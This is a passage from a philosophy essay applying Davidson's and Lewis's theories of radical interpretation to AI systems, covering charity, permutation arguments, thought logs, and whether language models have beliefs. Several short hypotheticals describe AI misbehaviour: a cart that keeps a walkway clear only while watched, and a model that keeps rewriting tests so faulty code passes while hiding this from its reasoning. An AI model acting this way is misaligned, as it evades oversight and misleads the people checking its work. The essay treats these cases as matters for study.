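- **The triangle principle.** Karl's beliefs should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours. If "ownsnay isyay itewhay" has the same truth conditions as "snow is white", he can't have a credence of 0.9 in one and 0.2 in the other.

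Rationalization has a precise form in decision theory. Of all the things Karl could do at a given moment, the one he does should have the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action and o is one of its possible outcomes. P(o | a) is Karl's credence that the outcome will occur if he takes the action, and U(o) is how much he wants it. The interpreter multiplies the two numbers for each outcome and adds up the results.

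Davidson's way of solving for belief and meaning together uses charity, generativity and the triangle principle. Lewis preferred an order that brings in rationalization and truthfulness and leaves the meanings until later:

1. Work out Karl's beliefs and desires, in our terms, from everything he does and all the evidence he has had, using rationalization and charity. His speech counts here only as more behaviour to explain.
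2. Find the meanings that fit those of his attitudes that concern speech, using truthfulness and generativity.
3. Use the triangle principle to state his beliefs and desires in his own language.

To apply this to the lamp system, we need it to do more than talk, so suppose it steers a cart that can recharge only beside a green lamp. When the battery runs low in clear air, the cart goes to lamp 1 or lamp 2. In fog it drives past lamp 2 and stops at lamp 1, though lamp 2 is closer. An observer who has never heard the word "glim" could suppose that the system wants to recharge, expects to do so at green lamps, and failed to recognise lamp 2 as green. When she then hears it reject "Lamp 2 is glim", she can match the sentence to a belief she has attributed to the system. The cart's route is also evidence against the system seeing every colour wrongly, since it would then probably have tried to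 recharge at the blue lamps.

The observer may need to look beyond this one system. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) wrote that he had stated his problem too individualistically, by asking about Karl without considering others of Karl's kind. For the lamp system, those others might be units of the same model. If they all use "glim" for blue, the observer has a reason to send this one for repair.

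### Whether beliefs can come before words

Davidson doubted that anyone could get far with the first of Lewis's steps, because he thought only speech reveals beliefs in any detail. Bennett reconstructs his argument with the example of a dog that seems to think there is a cat up a tree. The dog might take the cat for an enemy with fur, a creature roughly its own size, or whatever it chased yesterday. It might believe that the cat is up a tree, or only that the cat is out of sight somewhere above the ground. Because the dog can't speak, we can't tell which of these beliefs to attribute to it.

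The cart raises the same difficulty. It drove past lamp 2, which gives us a reason to think that the system did not take the lamp for a place to recharge. But the system may think of such places as green, as the colour of leaves, or only as similar to lamp 1.

But Davidson's own method also starts with a belief, since to hold a sentence true is to believe that it is true. He answered that this is a single attitude people can take towards any sentence, so the interpreter can detect it without making fine distinctions. Bennett finds this inadequate because, until the interpreter understands some of Kurt's language, she may be unable to tell whether he believes that a sentence is true or only that it is plausible, probable or desirable. To be justified in choosing "true", she would need evidence of how the sentence fits in with what Kurt values, because speakers normally aim at truth. She would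 then have to learn something about his desires before she could begin interpreting him.

Davidson continued to argue for decades that thought depends on language, partly because he thought only creatures who communicate can grasp the difference between how things are and how someone thinks they are. But he conceded that his reasons did not amount to "anything like a demonstration or proof".

The dog example shows that Lewis's first step will be easier for some beliefs than for others. An observer can learn much about where a system thinks it can recharge by following the cart. She would struggle to learn, just by watching Kurt, that he expects the rain to stop by Thursday. Lewis thought of the order of his steps as a convenience. If nobody could settle the attitudes first, we could look for beliefs, desires and meanings all at once and keep whatever best satisfied the six constraints. He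 said that this would be "no great defeat", since he was not looking for a practical method.

### Is charity optional?

Davidson thought that an interpreter must use charity, and can't treat it as a rule of thumb to drop when it stops being useful. He argued that if we can't interpret a creature as largely consistent and largely right, we have no reason to count it as having beliefs or as saying anything. On this view, a creature has to meet that standard to be a speaker.

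Davidson's main argument concerns what makes a belief about one thing rather than another. He imagines thinking that he sees a mouse disappear behind a chair, which could easily be a mistake. But if he did not also believe that a mouse is a small, four-footed animal and that people make chairs for sitting on, it would be doubtful that his mistake was about a mouse or a chair at all. So every false belief depends on true ones. Davidson adds that even if any one of our beliefs could be false, it doesn't follow that all of them could be, just as any one of the banknotes in his pocket could have the highest serial number, but they can't all have it.

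This argument leaves a gap, as Davidson acknowledged. Someone could know what mice are and still be wrong every time he thought he saw one. To close the gap, Davidson appeals to causes. The interpreter takes "ratón" to be about mice because mice, in good light, regularly cause the speaker to say it. In basic cases like this, the situations that normally cause a belief also determine what would make it true, so the belief can be false occasionally but not most of the time.

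Bennett doubts that massive error is unintelligible. He asks why a creature's "perceptual bad luck and intellectual frailty" could not combine to make most of its beliefs false, even about simple matters. He allows that we might not understand someone who was too unreasonable, but a person with misleading evidence can be reasonable and still wrong.

Davidson also imagined an interpreter who knows everything. He argued that she, like any interpreter, would have to find that she agreed with her subjects about most things. Since all her beliefs are true, most of theirs would have to be true as well. Bennett accepts that this follows if interpreters must share most of their subjects' beliefs. But he thinks the example makes that assumption look wrong, since it is hard to see why someone who knew everything could not understand a person who was mistaken about most things.

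The philosopher Colin McGinn pressed a similar objection in 1986 with the case of a brain in a vat, which receives electrical signals that imitate ordinary experience. According to Siantonas, McGinn supposes that the brain says, perhaps through a machine, "There is a round red thing before me." There never is one. An electrode regularly causes the remark, so Davidson's method seems to imply that the brain is talking about the electrode and is right. McGinn finds this incredible, especially since an ordinary person whose brain was in exactly the same state would be talking about something round and red. He thinks the interpreter should instead work out what the brain experiences and assume that it trusts its experience. The brain would then be talking about red things and be wrong nearly every time.

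Davidson accepted the consequence that McGinn found incredible. He wrote that if something systematically causes a brain's experiences, then the brain's thoughts are about that thing, and if nothing does, its thoughts have no content and so can't be mistaken. The dispute over massive error therefore depends on whether causes fix content in this way. Someone who doubts that they do can accept everything Davidson says about interpreters and still think a mind could be massively mistaken.

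McGinn also separates what an interpreter has to assume from what could exist. He thinks no one could interpret a person who systematically distrusted his own experience, but he does not conclude that such a person could not exist. Davidson often made that kind of inference. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* points to another example, in which he concluded from constraints on a radical interpreter that only creatures in communication with others can think.

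The lamp system with the faulty camera helps show how much error Davidson could allow. It learned "glim" as a word for blue, and later a fault swapped the colours. Since Davidson held that content depends partly on a history of causes, he could agree that just after the fault "glim" still meant blue and the system was wrong about the colour of every lamp. It would still be right that there were four lamps in a row. He could not agree that it had been wrong about everything from the beginning. If the camera had swapped the colours since the first day, "glim" would be about whichever lamps regularly caused the system to say it, so the system would not be wrong about their colour.

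Lewis made charity compulsory in a different way. He held that our common-sense theory of persons defines what belief is, so nothing counts as a system of beliefs unless it more or less fits the theory. But his version of charity requires only that Karl's beliefs make sense given his evidence. Bennett's unlucky creature meets that requirement, since anyone who reasoned as we do from such bad evidence would end up with mostly false beliefs.

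Bennett argues that a weaker claim would have been enough for Davidson anyway. To interpret someone, we need to be able to infer which of their sentences are true from which ones they hold true, and we can do that even if massive error is possible in principle. Bennett still advises the interpreter to begin by assuming that there are no errors. She should not attribute a mistake unless she can explain it, which requires knowing something about the subject's mind. With the lamp system, she would start by assuming that "glim" means green and change her mind if she found a repair log that mentioned the camera.

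## How many interpretations are left once charity has been applied?

Charity gave the interpreter a reason to prefer "green" to "blue" as the meaning of "glim". She compared whole sentences with the lamps and asked which meaning made the system right when it accepted "Lamp 1 is glim". But two interpretations can match on whether every whole sentence is true and still differ on what the words refer to. Charity gives her no reason to choose between them, because they make the system right and wrong on the same occasions.

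In Quine's rabbit example, charity leaves more than one interpretation. Suppose the linguist has ruled out deer and spirits. "Gavagai" could still refer to an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on the rabbit. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is one of its parts, so the speaker is right just as often on either reading. The linguist might point to the ear, then to a foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, he seems to mean the whole rabbit. But the phrase she translates as "is the same as" could mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then his answer fits rabbit parts too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the linguist's test, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard argued that someone could always adjust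 the translation again.

### Swapping the lamps

The permutation argument reaches a stronger conclusion and does not depend on finding a clever example. Suppose there are three lamps in a row. Lamps 1 and 2 are green, and lamp 3 is blue. The system calls them "Ro", "Mi" and "Ta", and uses "glim" for green.

Now pair lamp 1 with lamp 3, so that each is the other's counterpart, and let lamp 2 be its own counterpart. We can build a twisted interpretation with two rules:

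- A name refers to the counterpart of the lamp it ordinarily refers to.
- A predicate is true of a lamp if and only if it is ordinarily true of that lamp's counterpart.

| | Ordinary interpretation | Twisted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ro" refers to | lamp 1 | lamp 3 |
| "Mi" refers to | lamp 2 | lamp 2 |
| "Ta" refers to | lamp 3 | lamp 1 |
| "glim" is true of | lamps 1 and 2 | lamps 2 and 3 |
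| "Ro is glim" | true | true |
| "Mi is glim" | true | true |
| "Ta is glim" | false | false |

The two changes cancel out. On the twisted interpretation, "Ro is glim" is true if the counterpart of lamp 3 is green. That counterpart is lamp 1, so the sentence is true if lamp 1 is green, just as before. Words for relations work the same way. If "tov" ordinarily means "is to the left of", it means "is to the right of" on the twisted interpretation, which reverses the row. "Ro tov Mi" is true because lamp 3 is to the right of lamp 2. Sentences built with "not" and "and" keep their truth values because their parts do, and "Something is glim" stays true because "glim" still applies to two lamps.

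The interpreter can't rule out the twisted interpretation by changing a lamp's colour, as she did earlier to separate colour from number. If she turns lamp 1 blue, "Ro is glim" becomes false on both interpretations, since lamp 3 no longer has a green counterpart. Pointing doesn't help either. When she points to lamp 1 and the system says "That is Ro", "that" and "Ro" both refer to lamp 3 on the twisted interpretation.

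Three lamps allow 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 such schemes, counting the ordinary one. Ten objects allow 3,628,800. With a large enough domain, "London" could refer to Sydney. Williams (2008), in *The price of inscrutability*, calls this extreme inscrutability and contrasts it with moderate cases like the rabbit, where all the candidates are in the same place.

Williams divides the argument into two premises. The first is that a theory of what words refer to only has to give the right results for whole sentences. The second is that many theories do this. Williams proves the second premise for languages with far more structure than our lamp sentences, so anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to reject the first.

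Williams argues that if we accept the conclusion, we can't explain why valid reasoning is good reasoning. The pairing of objects can change from moment to moment, so "Ro" could refer to lamp 1 now and to lamp 3 a second later, with the predicates changing to match. Suppose someone reasons that Ro is glim, that Ro is switched on, and therefore that something is both glim and switched on. The form of this argument guarantees that the last claim follows only if "Ro" refers to the same thing in both premises, and on this view no fact makes that so.

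### When whole sentences change

The permutation argument preserves the truth value of every sentence. Quine thought that translations could also differ over whole sentences, so that the same sentence is true on one translation and false on another. He imagined two translators who agree about every sentence that reports what is in view. One attributes to the speaker the theory of the world that both translators accept, while the other attributes a strange rival theory that predicts all the same observations. Quine held that nothing in the speaker's behaviour could show which translator was right.

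In Davidson's more ordinary example, a woman uses "blue" for emeralds and other things most people call green. She may mean green by "blue" and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong about them. Davidson thought an interpreter could choose either option as long as they stuck to it. We faced the same choice with "glim". It is harder to dismiss than the swapped lamps because the woman is mistaken under only one of the two interpretations.

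### Alternative scales

Davidson was not alarmed by this, because he thought rival interpretations were different ways of stating the same facts. Water has a definite freezing point, whether we give it as 0 degrees Celsius or 32 degrees Fahrenheit. *A Defense of Derangement* (Pietroski 1994) quotes Davidson as writing that indeterminacy shows that "certain apparent distinctions are not significant". For example, if the numbers 1, 2 and 3 correctly describe how much someone values three options, then −17, −2 and 13 do too, because the gaps between them are still equal.

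The comparison suits the swapped lamps well, because the pairing of lamps converts one interpretation into the other just as a formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. In both cases we go wrong only if we mix the two. For example, someone who takes "Ro" from the twisted interpretation and "glim" from the ordinary one will conclude that the system thinks lamp 3 is green.

But an interpreter has a reason to resist the comparison, because she knows that 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature, while lamp 1 and lamp 3 are different lamps. This is Ludwig's objection again, and Davidson can answer it only by insisting that an interpreter's evidence settles all the facts about meaning. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, doubts this because language-processing experiments and brain studies may provide evidence that no radical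 interpreter has.

Davidson may not be entitled to the permutation argument. A twisted theory of English might take "Rome" to refer to the land 100 miles south of the city, and "is a city in Italy" to be true of any place 100 miles south of an Italian city. Williams (2008) argues in *Permutations and foster problems* that the principle Davidson needs to accept such a theory would also revive Foster's problem. An interpreter who accepts the theory about Rome would then have trouble rejecting one on which "dort" is true of people who are sleeping while the earth moves.

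The comparison with scales is weakest for the woman and her emeralds, because the choice between "green" and "blue" determines whether she is right, while the choice of scale doesn't affect whether a thermometer is accurate.

### Natural properties

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that nearly any consistent theory is true on some assignment of referents to its words. Lewis thought it obvious that our words have fairly definite meanings, so any argument to the contrary must have left something out. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) explains that the natural response is to add a constraint, for example that "Ro" refers to whichever lamp causes the system to say "Ro". Putnam replied that this only adds another sentence to our theory, and we can reinterpret "causes" along with everything else.

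Lewis answered that an interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, not just make a sentence about the constraint true. The constraint applies however anyone interprets the words used to state it. Lewis granted that he couldn't win a debate with this reply, since a sceptic can always ask what its words refer to, but it may still be correct.

Lewis favoured a constraint on the things referred to. Some properties mark real similarities between things, and he called these natural. Having a certain electric charge is perfectly natural, being green is less so, and having a green counterpart under our pairing of lamps is much less so. Other things being equal, the correct interpretation assigns the more natural properties. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains that he counted a property as more natural the shorter its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. An interpreter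 has to balance naturalness against fit with what speakers say.

Lewis saw the same problem in thought, even without language. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, shows how to rearrange a subject's beliefs and desires without changing any prediction of what the subject will do. Suppose our cart works beside a sealed storeroom. In one possible world the storeroom is empty, and in another it is on fire, but the cart gets the same evidence and does the same things in both. On the sensible interpretation, the cart has a credence of 0.99 that the room is empty, and values that outcome at 10. It has a credence of 0.01 that the room is on fire, and values that at −100. The perverse interpretation swaps both pairs of numbers:

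Sensible: (0.99 × 10) + (0.01 × −100) = 8.9

Perverse: (0.01 × −100) + (0.99 × 10) = 8.9

Under both interpretations, the credences add up to 1 and the expected values are the same, so the same choices are rational. But under the second interpretation, the cart is almost certain there is a fire next door and is pleased about it.

Charity in Lewis's sense excludes the second interpretation, because nobody with the cart's evidence should expect a fire. But to apply charity, we need to know which expectations are reasonable, and Lewis thought that natural properties help determine this. Philosophers use the invented word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue. We think it reasonable to expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green rather than grue, and Lewis explains this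 by saying that green is the more natural property.

Lewis treated arithmetic in the same way. "Quaddition", an operation invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke, gives the same answers as addition for small numbers, but gives 5 if either number is above some limit. If a student has never worked with numbers above the limit, all her answers so far fit both operations. We can't always appeal to what she would do with larger numbers, since she might give up and complain that the problems are too hard. Lewis says she means addition by default, because quaddition is less natural, and that she could mean quaddition only if something about her counted in favour of it.

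Williams doubts this solution because it needs a way to weigh naturalness against fit, and it needs properties like green to count as natural enough. Williams argues that it fails unless we accept the surprising view that some fundamental properties emerge only in larger systems. Naturalness also doesn't help with the woman and her emeralds, since blue is as natural as green.

### Starting from perception

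Robert Williams's own theory, set out in a 2020 book, explains meaning in three stages. *The Metaphysics of Representation* (Williams 2021) summarises the theory, using a thermostat as an example. A metal strip inside the thermostat bends as the room warms up, and each position of the strip represents a temperature because the strip's function is to respond to that temperature. The first stage gives a similar account of what perception represents. This account can't extend directly to beliefs, because a person can believe on good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow and be wrong, even though nothing in her has malfunctioned. So at the second stage, the correct interpretation of her beliefs and desires is the one that makes her most rational, given what she perceives and does. At the third stage, language gets its content from thought through convention.

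This gives Williams a reason to reject twisted interpretations. Suppose the cart has recharged at many green lamps and now expects to recharge at the next one. On the ordinary interpretation, it has generalised sensibly from its experience, while on the twisted one it has generalised about lamps with green counterparts, a property that explains nothing. Williams (2021) argues in *Reply to Critics* that the twisted interpretation is wrong because it makes the thinker less responsive to reasons.

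Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, thinks Williams could do without most of this. If perception already has content, perhaps it can determine the rest. But perception has a limited range, so two interpretations could agree about everything within 100 metres and differ about everything beyond. Williams calls this the bubble puzzle. Chalmers answers that if a thinker can perceive that two things are one metre apart, she can use the same concept to think about something 200 metres away.

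Williams replies that function alone won't determine the content of that concept. In the lamp example, an internal symbol that responds whenever one lamp is to the left of another also responds whenever one is to the right of another, because these are the same events. Its function therefore can't settle which relation it stands for, so Williams appeals instead to what would make the thinker rational.

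Chalmers has another objection that matters more for AI. We can easily imagine someone who never learns from experience, or who has no morals, and still say what that person believes. This suggests good inductive reasoning is not part of what gives beliefs their content. Williams admits that the theory can make predictions about an alien mind only if we first know what rationality would be for that mind. His solution therefore works best for creatures that reason as we do, and an interpreter would also have to find out how far any given AI system does so.

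### One system, two logs

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), an abstract for a philosophy and psychology conference in Utrecht, uses this problem to challenge Chalmers's proposal for "thought logging", a running record of an AI system's beliefs, desires and other attitudes. It argues that if several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint on interpretation, there may be no unique sequence of thoughts to record. The log would then depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand.

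For example, two engineers could interpret the same cart differently. One engineer's log might read "believes the storeroom is empty, and is content", while the other's reads "believes the storeroom is on fire, and is content". A manager would trust the cart after reading the first log but switch it off after reading the second.

The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or justify constraints of ideal rationality or behaviour that are strict enough to leave only one interpretation, but there are other options. Lewis's naturalness constrains contents without requiring the subject to be ideally rational, and it favours the first log. Davidson would deny that the log has to be unique, just as a temperature can be recorded in either Celsius or Fahrenheit. The abstract also gives no example of an AI system for which two sets of attitudes satisfy every reasonable constraint.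 It does establish that anyone who publishes a thought log should state the constraints used to produce it, and that two engineers can produce different logs without either making an error.

### Differences that would matter

How much a developer should worry about having several interpretations left depends on how they differ. If the system's belief is recorded in one log as "lamp 1 is green" and in the other as "lamp 3 has a green counterpart", the developer can ignore the difference, because both logs are right or wrong in the same circumstances and lead to the same predictions of behaviour in every situation.

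The perverse interpretation is strange even in the storeroom case, which looks more serious. Lewis's swap works only between worlds in which the cart has the same evidence throughout, so it would not apply if the cart opened the door and saw flames. On the perverse interpretation, then, the cart likes fires it never detects but has the usual dislike of fires it does detect. We have no reason to believe it has such a desire, which would never show in anything it did.

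Interpretations like "grue" are different because they lead to conflicting predictions about cases nobody has seen yet. Suppose "glim" applies to green lamps first seen before 2030 and to blue lamps first seen from 2030 on. Every answer so far fits both this reading and "green", so if we took "glim" to mean "green", the system would surprise us only when someone installs a new lamp in 2030. We can test for quaddition today by giving the system larger numbers.

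The same pattern can arise with goals. Suppose the cart has always kept a walkway clear, but always with an inspector present. It may want the walkway clear at all times, or only while the inspector is watching. The first goal is simpler, but we can't choose it for that reason alone, as we can with addition. Lewis used naturalness to choose between interpretations that fit equally well whatever evidence the subject might receive, including evidence it never gets. The developer has seen only what the cart does with an inspector there. Before relying on the simpler goal, she should send the inspector home and watch the walkway through a camera that the cart can't detect.

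## Are a language model's outputs good enough evidence for charity?

Charity was easy to apply to the lamp system because the system faced the same lamps as its interpreter, reported what its camera showed, and was the only one of its kind. A language model may have nothing in view, may guess instead of reporting, and may be holding thousands of conversations at once. It also learned to write by predicting what people had written, so its sentences might be true only because those people were right.

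### Answers without knowledge

Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true. With a language model, she has to pick these out from its answers, but models often answer even when they don't know. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, describes asking ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac married. It usually named Berdychiv, a town in Ukraine, but on one trial it said Paris.

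A student who writes "1742" in an exam to avoid leaving a blank may not believe that the battle took place in 1742. An interpreter who took every answer to be sincere would still have to attribute a false belief for each mistake of this kind.

Wrong guesses weaken the case for charity more when the model can answer fewer questions correctly. Suppose it guesses wrongly on 60 percent of the questions it can't answer correctly and leaves the rest unanswered. If it gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, it guesses wrongly on 60 of the other 100, and about 6 percent of its answers are false. If it gets only 300 right, it guesses wrongly on 420 of the other 700, and about 58 percent of its answers are false. So on subjects where the model is usually right, the interpreter can still treat most of its answers as things it holds true, but not on obscure subjects.

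She also has to learn the particular model's habits. If one model usually admits that it doesn't know and another usually guesses, a wrong answer from the first is better evidence of a false belief than one from the second. She can also repeat a question in several new conversations. If the model names a different town each time, it was probably guessing, but if it keeps naming the same wrong town, it may have a false belief, or its training may make that guess the most likely one.

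Some philosophers doubt that a machine can be sincere or insincere. According to Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), Bernard Williams thought that a speaker can make a sincere assertion only if it could have chosen to make an insincere one, and that machines lack the will to choose.

Frankish also denies that chatbots assert anything, but still attributes beliefs to them. In a typical trial, ChatGPT said that Balzac married in Berdychiv, that he was not in Rome that day, and that a fan who wants to see where he married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks you could predict these answers only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married there. But he finds no reason to attribute a desire to inform anyone, since ChatGPT has no needs that informing people would serve. He attributes a single desire, to play a "chat game" in which good moves are informative, truthful,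 relevant and clear.

If Frankish is right, the interpreter still has evidence, because a model that is trying to make truthful moves will tend to produce sentences it believes. But the interpreter has to know which version of the game the model is playing. When a user asks for a story, the rules change and false sentences may be the best moves.

### When training changes the words

Lewis dealt with insincerity by setting aside the cases in which Karl has a reason to deceive. This works if Karl's own beliefs and desires explain why his words don't match his conduct, but training can cause the same mismatch in a model without giving it any reason to deceive.

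Suppose developers want a model to stop taking shortcuts, such as rewriting a test so that faulty code passes. They penalise the model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by taking just as many without mentioning them.

In the second case, someone who read only the reasoning would conclude that the model had stopped taking shortcuts. To find her mistake, she would need to know what the developers were penalising and compare what the model wrote with what it did. Looking for a motive would not reveal the mistake, because the penalty could make the model mention shortcuts less often whether or not it wanted to hide them.

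### Right because people were right

Suppose the lamp system has a recording instead of a camera. A watchman once walked along the row describing each lamp, and the system plays the relevant part of his description when someone asks a question. All four answers are true if "glim" means green, so an interpreter applying charity would choose that reading. The reading is correct, but the beliefs behind the answers were the watchman's.

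A language model learned from people who were mostly right about everyday things. Even if it only reproduced patterns in their writing, its output would look largely true and coherent when read as English. This is the imitation objection to using charity on language models, and we can state it in terms of probability. Let E be the observation that the English reading makes the model mostly right:

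odds of belief after E = odds of belief before E × P(E | belief) / P(E | imitation)

If a piece of evidence is about as likely under imitation as under belief, the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 and the evidence hardly changes the odds of belief. An interpreter learns more from a test that a system would probably fail if it were only imitating. If the chance of passing is 0.9 with belief and 0.3 with imitation, a pass triples the odds of belief.

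*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses the view that models, like printing presses, pass on information without creating any. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even a sentence nobody has written before could inherit its meaning from human writing, though they think the view is harder to defend when a model refers to something new. The usefulness of reading a model's outputs as English also does not show that the model believes anything. Mallory compares talking to a chatbot with a game of make-believe. If someone tells you to imagine Italy as a boot with the town of Crotone on its arch, you learn where Crotone is, and neither of you has to believe that Italy is a boot.

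Sometimes the imitation is obvious. Dung and Thormann (2026) quote a model describing its fear of public speaking, with a racing heart and sweaty palms. Read as ordinary English, the description is false. The principle of humanity doesn't make the error understandable either, because nothing in the model's circumstances would lead anyone to conclude that it had a heart or palms. A better explanation is that the model was writing what a nervous person would write. But actors still have their own beliefs while playing a part, so the example doesn't show that everything a model writes is imitation.

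To get past the objection, an interpreter needs questions whose answers the training text could not have supplied. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network to do modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. At first the network memorised the answers, so it got every training example right but did badly on new sums. After 10,000 passes through the training data, it had learned a general method and got the new sums right too. Its answers to the training examples were correct at both stages, so someone who saw only those answers could not have told whether the network had memorised them or worked them out.

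Goldstein and Levinstein report a similar result for the board game Othello. Every game starts with one of four moves. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves from games that began with any one of three of these moves, and it did equally well in games that began with the fourth.

An interpreter can test whether a chatbot is simply copying text by inventing a village, describing its roads, saying in a later message that one of them is closed, and asking for directions. If the directions avoid the closed road, the chatbot can't have copied them from an old text about the village. But it could work out what follows from the story without believing it, so the interpreter needs further evidence to distinguish belief from supposition.

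### What the interpreter and the model can both see

Davidson's interpreter could start with sentences such as "Es regnet" because she and Kurt could both see the rain. A model that takes in only text doesn't perceive the weather. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan contrasts such systems with human infants, who learn language by interacting with other speakers and with the world they share.

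Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with an imaginary octopus. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable, and a very intelligent octopus listens in until it can imitate one of them. Then one islander invents a catapult and writes about it. Can the octopus, which has never seen anything on the islands, think about the catapult?

Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view, but they point out that the octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see. They add that text still connects a model to the causes of what people write. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing affects the model, though through a longer causal chain than the one from a cat to someone's eyes.

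This may explain how a model's internal states could be about cats. It helps an interpreter less, because she wants to observe the cause and the response together. She can't put a cat in front of a text-only model and see whether it accepts "There is a cat here."

She and the model do share one scene, the conversation itself. "Your last message contained a number" is true after some messages and false after others, and she can change whether it is true by sending another message. If a model used a language she didn't know, she might learn its words for "number", "question" and "long" this way, but she could not learn its word for "rain".

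Images give her more evidence. Some models process pictures and text together, so she can show one a photograph of the four lamps, edit lamp 3 from blue to green, and see whether its answers change. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention PaLM-E, a Google system that combined a language model with a robotic arm and could pick out a bag of crisps from other objects on a counter.

Coding agents are language models that edit files, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. They too share an environment with their interpreter. "The login test fails" is true at some times and false at others, like "Es regnet", and the interpreter can make it true by breaking the login code.

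She may also have a record of every file the agent opened, which makes the principle of humanity easier to apply than it was with Kurt. If the agent read yesterday's results and then wrote that the login test passes, its mistake is understandable. If it had just run the test and seen it fail, she needs another explanation, such as a misreading, a guess or a lie.

Actions outside the conversation also bear on a doubt Frankish raises about his own view. ChatGPT may have no beliefs about Balzac or Berdychiv, and believe only that the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good move in the chat game. Frankish suspects that this interpretation and his own predict the same replies. That is plausible for a system that only chats. But if an agent can also buy train tickets and books Sally a trip to Berdychiv, the simpler explanation is that it believes the wedding took place there.

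When the agent writes about Balzac's wedding, there is still no scene that both it and the interpreter can observe. She has to rely on words she has already interpreted in other sentences, as Davidson's interpreter did with "Schnee ist weiss".

### Which entity has the beliefs?

Two instances of the same model may have been told different things, for example one that a footbridge is closed and the other that it is open. An interpreter who combines their answers will conclude that a single subject is contradicting itself. Before she applies charity, she has to decide which answers come from the same subject.

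*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates for where the mind might be. The model itself, as a set of weights, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. Chalmers rejects it partly for these reasons. A particular piece of hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may process one reply in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip serves several conversations at once. The remaining candidate is the instance, whatever hardware it runs on.

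A chatbot service may switch to a different model partway through a conversation. For this reason, Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), identifies the conversational partner with the whole thread, meaning the full series of successive instances.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing in a conversation lasts long enough to be a subject, because only the transcript connects one step of the computation to the next. Keeling and Street (2026) call this kind of view illusionism, since it treats the character a user talks to as a projection of the user's own mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries information from the model's earlier processing as well as from the words. They calculate that when Meta's Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, it draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. Birch could answer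 that the model would compute all of this again if given the same transcript. But earlier states still guide later answers, which is all an interpreter needs.

Another candidate is the persona, the character that a model adopts. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Long conversations can draw a model away from the Assistant. Many users have reported meeting a character that describes itself as conscious, which Chalmers calls "Aura".

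Beckmann and Butlin tested how a persona persists in Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the model had already taken on a persona called Aura. They shifted the stored activations from the model's earlier replies about 15 percent towards the Assistant persona, without changing the text. Then they asked "Who are you?" ten times. Every time, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited model called itself a "language model". The experiment was small and used only one model, but it suggests that the instance carries its persona forward in its internal states.

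To decide whether Aura is a new subject, Goldstein and Lederman (2025), whose account Beckmann and Butlin discuss, would look for an entity whose behavior a simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires predicts well, without dividing the system too finely. They choose instances, which they expect to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue any goals in the prompt. Beckmann and Butlin point out that these expectations would not predict Aura, because users can reach it without asking for it. They suggest that each persona in a conversation might be a separate mind, or that one persona might be a single mind spread across many conversations.

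The instance is the best place for an interpreter of beliefs to start. If the engineer's chatbot turns into Aura, it can still draw on the inspection report he pasted in earlier. Beckmann and Butlin compare this kind of change to what happened to Phineas Gage, a railway worker who kept his memories but whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his brain. If the interpreter treated Aura as a new subject, she would have to explain how it already knew about the footbridge. She would again face contradictions between conversations if she treated every Aura as one subject. She should still note which persona is active, since it may affect which sentences she can take as sincere.

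The philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a belief must be able to change in response to evidence also favours the instance. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that a model can respond to evidence within a conversation, even though its weights stay the same.

A claim about what "the model" believes is then a generalisation about its instances, so it needs testing across many conversations. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) gave eight models a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Each model's answers varied little over ten attempts. Telling a model "You are a philosopher" did not affect these answers, and telling it that it was a tax accountant changed them only slightly. Such prompts had larger effects on a second survey, which covered authority, morality and the nature of reality, among other subjects. A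 171-word prompt about mindfulness and compassion shifted more than half of the positions there. The first set of answers is therefore a better basis than the second for a claim about the model in general.

Stable answers may still be insincere. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that a further-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B rated the world as less good, less safe and less alive than the base version did. The further training may have changed what the model believes about the world, or only how it fills in questionnaires.

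### The case for attributing beliefs

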